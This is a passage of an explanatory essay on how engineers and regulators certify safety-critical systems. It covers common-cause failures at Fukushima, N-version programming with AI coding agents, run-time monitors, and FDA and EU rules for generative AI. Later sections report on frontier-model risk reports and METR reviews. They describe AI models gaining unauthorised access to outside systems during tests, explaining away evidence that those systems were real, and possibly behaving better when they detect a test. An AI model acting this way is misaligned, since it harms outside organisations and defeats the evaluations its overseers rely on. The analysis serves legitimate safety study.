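Now suppose 1 in 20 generator failures has a cause that stops all three, such as contaminated fuel. The chance of losing all three is then about 1/100 × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the reactor fuel melts once in 200,000 years, 500 times as often as if the generators failed independently. A fourth generator would hardly help, because the contaminated fuel would stop it too. A backup that uses a different energy source would help much more.

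This kind of calculation helps engineers decide which listed weakness to fix first. But the analysts might have overlooked a flood that cuts off the grid and drowns all the generators once in 1,000 years. Even with the same chance of restoring power, that flood alone would melt the fuel once in 5,000 years. The omission could easily go unnoticed for decades because, as Downer objects, the world has too little reactor experience to check such calculations. Extra layers are meant to protect the plant in such a case, but they can do so only if the flood does not disable them too.

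### How one flood defeated several layers at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 metres high struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. The tsunami knocked out most of the electrical power the operators needed to cool it, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

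The International Atomic Energy Agency examined the layers of defence at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in its 2015 report on the accident there. The first layer was meant to keep normal operation reliable, the second to return the plant to a safe state after a disturbance, and the third to control an accident with safety systems. The flood caused common-cause failures in all three. A fourth layer was meant to limit the damage from a severe accident, but the operators had lost the instruments and controls it required.

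Containment also depended on electricity. Without power, operators could not cool the containment vessels and struggled to vent them to relieve pressure. All three vessels eventually failed. The same disaster disrupted the emergency response outside the plant. Damage to roads and communications made it hard to open the emergency centre 5 kilometres away, and radiation forced staff to leave it within days.

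Before the 2011 flood at Fukushima Daiichi, the plant's operator, TEPCO, had made a trial calculation using a 2002 earthquake model and got flood levels similar to those that occurred. TEPCO was still evaluating the result when the flood came and had added no protection because of it. Its probabilistic assessments did not consider flooding inside the plant, and its accident guidelines did not cover several reactors losing power at once. The IAEA concluded that defence in depth remained valid but that its layers needed to be more independent and more varied.

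### Portable equipment for unspecified emergencies

In March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool indefinitely without their permanently installed AC power sources. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, the industry's response, called FLEX, has staff first use equipment already installed in the plant, then portable equipment kept on the site, and finally supplies from elsewhere.

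The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wanted nuclear plants to be able to respond to extreme events "no matter what the cause", Power Magazine reported. According to the institute's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, each site has several sets of portable equipment, such as pumps and generators, with standard connection points on the plant. Centres in Phoenix and Memphis can deliver more equipment within 24 hours.

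FLEX can serve many emergencies because its planners started from the functions a plant must restore, such as cooling the fuel. A portable pump can supply water after a flood, a fire or an attack, so planners don't have to predict which will happen. But staff must be able to reach the pump, connect it and find water before the fuel overheats. If the plant's batteries last eight hours and setup takes six, a two-hour delay from a blocked road would leave no margin. FLEX may also be of little use if radiation keeps staff away from the connection points.

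Staff also have to remember how to use the equipment. The NRC's guidance calls for drills every eight years. One commenter on the 2019 rule wanted them at least every three years, arguing that skills would decline between drills. The NRC kept the eight-year interval and left drills out of the rule, partly so that plants could develop other kinds of training.

In 2026 the NRC proposed using the frequency of the initiating event to classify the events that plants must prepare for, according to its slides. That can make the treatment of known events more consistent, but it doesn't help with unlisted ones.

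### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Three copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running them side by side gives no protection against a software fault. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification. The system runs all of them and uses the majority answer. The predicted benefits depended on the programs failing independently.

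In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

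Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Four students independently made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and that voting could still help, though by less than expected in theory.

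AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents based on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

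Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, the group average would have been less than one. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But in 10,296 of those groups, the vote could not have gone wrong, because at least two of the three programs were among the 27 that never failed on their own.

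Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 across 224 programming problems and 12 models. That was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was below 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models therefore helps, but a developer cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

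The developer also cannot easily test whether very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, the rate is more than 300 times higher, but a year of continuous testing would have only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing a joint failure.

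### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also give a complex controller a much simpler backup. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the system and switches to the backup before the complex controller can cause harm. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes this arrangement. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup by conventional means, so the safety argument does not depend on the complex controller always being right.

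Suppose a learned controller is flying a drone towards the edge of its permitted area. The fallback only has to brake. The monitor checks the drone's position and speed every *T* seconds, and it must switch early enough to stop the drone even if the learned controller speeds up until the next check. If the speed is *v*, the greatest possible acceleration is *b* and the fallback slows the drone at a rate *a*, the monitor must switch when the distance to the edge is no more than

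*vT* + ½*bT*² + (*v* + *bT*)² / 2*a*.

The first two terms are the distance the drone could cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance after that. At 20 metres per second, with checks every half second and *a* and *b* both 4 metres per second squared, the result is

10 + 0.5 + 60.5 = 71 metres.

If the monitor waited until the drone reached the edge, the drone would stop at least 50 metres outside.

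The formula works for any mistake by the learned controller, including one nobody has imagined, but it requires correct figures for position, speed and braking. If a strong tailwind reduced the braking rate to 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone would need about 107 metres to stop and could end up 36 metres outside the area. A larger margin would prevent this but leave the learned controller less space to work in.

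### Neural networks with a conventional safety net

The fallback can be more than an emergency stop, as it is in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. The conventional version looks up its advice in tables of about 4 gigabytes, which are difficult to fit on an aircraft's computers. Neural networks can imitate the tables in about 3 megabytes, according to Pagetti (2023), but they sometimes give different advice.

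*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes keeping the parts of the tables that the networks imitate badly. The researchers divided encounters into 304,000 boxes by the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading. For each box, they used mathematical verification tools to check whether the networks could give any advice that the tables would not give there. They listed the boxes where the tools could not rule this out.

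In flight, a checking module identifies the box that contains the encounter. If that box is on the list, the system uses the saved part of the tables; otherwise, it uses the networks. For the two networks the researchers selected, the list took up only about 4 kilobytes.

These proofs cover every encounter inside a box, but the researchers checked only horizontal manoeuvres and fixed both aircraft's speeds at values they considered usually the worst case. In about 13 per cent of boxes, the tables contain more than one piece of advice, and the networks may give any of them. The method also depends on the tables being right. If they give bad advice in some kind of encounter, the networks can copy it and the safety net will not intervene.

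### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check that the inputs to a learned component resemble those expected during development. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, treats this check as a prerequisite for any guarantee of performance on new data. For this reason, EASA already asks applicants how they will detect changes in the data.

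Conditions that engineers have listed can be straightforward to monitor. Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* proposes monitoring altitude, light, weather and position during a flight. Recognising an unfamiliar object in a camera image is harder, because nobody can specify in advance what it will look like. Researchers usually score how unusual each image is for the model and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

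In 2018, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images, on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. They set the threshold so that 5 per cent of familiar images caused a false alarm. ODIN then detected 95.7 per cent of images from a different collection, compared with 65.3 per cent for an earlier method that used the network's own confidence. But its developers had tuned it using examples of unfamiliar images. Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues later criticised this as unrealistic, and a detector tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image may do worse on another.

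Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. In 2021, Stanislav Fort and colleagues reported that, on a difficult test, the best existing method gave an unfamiliar image a higher novelty score than a familiar one 85 per cent of the time. They raised this to 96 per cent with a model first trained on a much larger collection of images. Part of the improvement may have come from that collection making the "unfamiliar" objects less unfamiliar to the model.

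Even at ODIN's rates, a car that pulled over at every alarm would be unusable. Suppose its monitor examines a million scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It would detect about 96 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 520 would be real. The developer could raise the threshold to cut false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

### Somewhere safe to go, and a line to guard

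An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safer. A drone can hover or land, but an airliner cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must keep it flying. Shutting down the Fukushima reactors did not make them safe, because the fuel still needed cooling. The fallback for Cruise's taxi was to pull over, which injured the pedestrian further because she was underneath. Designers therefore need to show that the fallback leads to a safe state from any state in which the monitor might trigger it, and that the failure that triggers the fallback does not also disable it.

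The monitor also needs a boundary it can measure. The edge of a drone's permitted area is easy to define, and the monitor can calculate how close the drone can safely get to it. For ACAS Xu, the researchers could find the dangerous boxes because the tables already specified the advice for every encounter. Nobody has a comparable table of correct diagnoses for every X-ray. A monitor can reject an image that is too dark or comes from an unapproved scanner, but to catch a wrong diagnosis on an ordinary-looking image, it would have to do some of the diagnosis itself.

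## What happens to certification when a system has no fixed purpose?

Software that checks feeding tubes performs one task on one kind of image. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, responds to almost anything a person types, so its developer cannot write an intended use that covers everything people will do with it. Regulators already face this problem because companies want to turn such models into medical devices.

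### Medical devices that contain a language model

In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI, which composes new text, images or sound instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) notes that medical devices using generative AI can have "potentially unbounded outputs". Many also rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that may change rapidly and may not itself be a medical device.

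The committee wanted manufacturers to describe specific uses, the limits they place on inputs and outputs, how often the device makes things up, and whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. If answers vary, testers have to ask each question many times. If a chatbot answers a question dangerously 1 time in 100, a tester who asks it once will see a safe answer 99 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 300 safe answers in a row to rule out a rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and a patient who words the question differently may still get a worse reply.

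Members accepted that a manufacturer may know little about a foundation model that someone else trained. They discussed an interim phase of limited use before a large launch, as drug trials move from small groups to large ones. They also supported combining the outputs of several models, which probably helps less than one would hope because different models often make the same mistakes.

A manufacturer can make a broad model resemble an ordinary device by giving it a narrow intended use. In early 2025, for instance, Aidoc announced FDA clearance for software that flags rib fractures and runs on the company's foundation model. Testers can count the software's correct and incorrect flags regardless of what else the model can do. It is much harder to narrow the intended use of a system meant for open-ended conversation.

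Suppose a manufacturer builds a chatbot to explain discharge instructions to knee-replacement patients. It instructs the model to discuss nothing else, adds a filter that blocks other topics, and gets no dangerous answers to 3,000 typical questions. The rule of three then puts the rate of dangerous answers below 1 in 1,000 for questions like those. But if 100,000 patients ask 20 questions each, 5 per cent of the questions are about something else, and the filter misses 2 per cent of those, the model will answer 2,000 questions of kinds that nobody tested. Other questions will fall only partly within the intended use. For example, a patient who asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee may not mention that she also takes warfarin, which a careful nurse would check.

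The supplier of the foundation model may also update the model. A predetermined change control plan covers only the changes a manufacturer has described, and the manufacturer may not know what its supplier has changed.

A narrow label also does not protect people who use the general model directly. In November 2025 the committee met again to discuss generative AI for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices under discussion as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, among similar purposes. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members worried about how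 easily people are swayed by what AI tells them, how to monitor for suicidal thoughts, and the effects of long-term use. These worries all apply equally to a general chatbot that a lonely person uses every night. American law defines a medical device by its intended use, so the same model may need clearance if one company sells it as therapy but not if another sells it as an assistant.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains 26 questions and proposes no policy change, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA paper would sort each function by how independently it acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that functions for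 patients might need tighter controls than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

The FDA suggests a "competency-based" approach to evidence before release, in which a device is first tested on benchmarks and then has to perform in clinical use. Doctors qualify in a similar way, but a few hundred exam questions are enough for them because examiners know roughly what else a person who answers them can do. Someone who can diagnose a rare blood disorder, for example, will almost certainly notice that a dose is ten times too high. Nobody has established that language models' abilities go together as reliably, so a high score supports a weaker conclusion about what else a model can do.

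*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists master files for foundation models among its other topics. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers can rely on without seeing it. This could ease the problem of the unknown foundation model if suppliers choose to file.

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device when the committee first met, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The campaign group Public Citizen told the committee that such devices needed stricter oversight than existing rules provide. After the 2026 paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet used the technology in a regulated way. There are therefore no recalls or injury reports from cleared devices to judge a narrow label by.

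### What the developers of frontier models publish

No regulator certifies frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) the way the FAA certifies an airliner. Developers decide when to release them, and some publish a risk report explaining why they consider the danger acceptable.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first risk report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, and its report also covered biological and chemical weapons and the automation of research.

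Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misalignment as eight claims with supporting claims beneath them, much like a safety case. One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This is a claim that a list is complete, like the side claim in the driverless taxi's case.

Anthropic also considers it "very unlikely" that a model has an unknown, severe form of misalignment that affects everything it does. It bases this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. To use invented numbers, suppose each line of evidence would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model 1 time in 5. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together 1 time in 625. But if 1 in 10 badly misaligned models could behave well whenever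 anyone was examining them, the chance would be at least 1 in 10, because that ability could defeat several lines of evidence at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The same report disclosed a common-cause failure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) explains that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and tested the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing recorded that the blocking had stopped. A safety argument that counted the filter and the log as two separate layers would have been wrong throughout this period. Anthropic later searched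 the conversations and found 1,197 that looked high-risk, all but 62 of which came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker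 than outsiders could tell.

A model's limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm from an unlisted failure, because it limits the damage whatever the cause. Low speed does the same for a car, but the car stays slow, while each new model tends to be more capable than the last. The argument therefore has to be made again for every model, and at some point it will no longer hold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on limited capability.

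METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show this. In November, METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

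The reviewers had less power than an aviation regulator. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access for a related study in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Aircraft manufacturers also have trade secrets, but they cannot withhold evidence from the FAA and still expect a certificate. Readers of METR's study have to trust its judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

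### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them, because they have no fixed purpose to classify them by. A model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider doesn't need an authority's approval before releasing the model. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

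Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it, and have independent evaluators assess the model. They can skip this evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. This exemption resembles substantial equivalence for medical devices and has the same weakness, which is that the earlier model may have only a short record.

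### When the test reaches the outside world

Nobody was hurt when the Comet's cabin split in the water tank at Farnborough. Engineers in most fields can assume that a failure during a test will affect nothing outside it, or at least, as in a drug trial, will harm only people who agreed to take part. That assumption has already proved false for AI agents, which can operate computers by themselves.

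Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection live. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public versions, which is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do, so people outside the test had less protection than they would have had from the public versions.

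Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The models explained away inconvenient evidence, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better network settings would have prevented these four incidents but not a fifth in the UK AI Security Institute's testing, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Other companies have had the same problem. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its systems.

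Anthropic's search for further cases also shows how hard it is to know what has happened in testing on this scale. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the search would have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs.

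These events suggest that testing a powerful model needs its own safety argument before the tests begin. Trials of new drugs already work this way, since a company needs permission before giving anyone the first dose.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software could recognise an official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the software recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully only during the test, and on the road the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests on the same rig would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable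 instruments on board.

A language model can also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unlikely story or a company with no history. If it behaves better when it detects them, its test results will be better than its behaviour in use.

A model that recognises a test might still behave exactly as it would anywhere else, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to deceive regulators. But the tests can no longer establish that it does. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no bad behaviour, but the model suspected a test in 960 of them. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the rate of bad behaviour if all 1,000 scenarios count, but about 7.5 per cent if only the other 40 are a fair guide to real use.

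How much this matters depends on how often a model thinks it might be in a test while working for real customers. If it does so as often as in tests, the two settings would be comparable again. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models acted on real systems while discounting signs that the systems were real. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real could do harm if it mistakes real work for a test.

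Improvement is also hard to measure when a model can recognise tests. If a new model misbehaves in fewer scenarios than the old one but more often identifies scenarios as likely tests, it may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests.

The equivalent of the West Virginia road test is to monitor models in real use, as Anthropic does with its own staff's use of Claude. But while portable instruments could measure a car's exhaust on any journey, a model may never get the chance to do something catastrophic in ordinary use. To find out what it would do, testers have to invent a situation, and the model may be able to tell that it isn't real.

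### Should governments approve these models as they do drugs or aircraft?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also proposed required approval. Its model was the FDA, with approval at set points and continued scrutiny after release.

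The best argument for the drug model is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. That rule let Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market. A regulator with the same power over AI could find the evidence inadequate, as METR did, and block the system's release without needing a complete list of its dangers.

The aviation model has supporters too. Levy and Perl want to give AI systems a limit on failures like the one for aircraft. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify countries' oversight of AI, drawing on how the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators. Countries could then refuse to trade in AI products with countries that fell short.

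In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell question whether drug-style approval would suit AI. They think it is hard to say what the regulator would be approving, because a drug is a particular molecule, while the same AI model can behave differently after further training or when a customer connects it to new tools. They also point out that the harms are deeply uncertain and may reach people who don't use the product, a problem that drug trials also handle badly.

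Regulators approve drugs and airliners before they are sold, but for AI models that may also be too late. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of a model than from use inside the company. Its August assessment covered a model it had no plans to release, so a licence to sell would never have applied. A regulator worried about the risks of internal use would have to step in before training or before that use began.

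Service experience would help less than it does in aviation, even though there would be more of it. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, it will complete about 18 billion in six months, far more than the number of flights any airliner type has made. Common failures should show up quickly if anyone is looking. But a developer may then replace the model with one that behaves differently, and catastrophic failures need to be found before they happen in service.

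The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to licensing on other grounds. They argued in 2023 that it would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper and would concentrate the technology in a few companies. The enforcement argument is weaker for the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train, but cheaper models will eventually be able to do the same things.

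In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each frontier AI company give outside evaluators such as METR the same continuing access as employees, modelled on the access supervisors have in some banks. He committed Anthropic to doing so. This would let evaluators examine training and internal use as well as finished models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to the companies (which METR has itself disclosed), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. A law could fix the last problem by giving evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw.

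Congress is considering the Frontier Act, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubts that passing Anthropic's draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.
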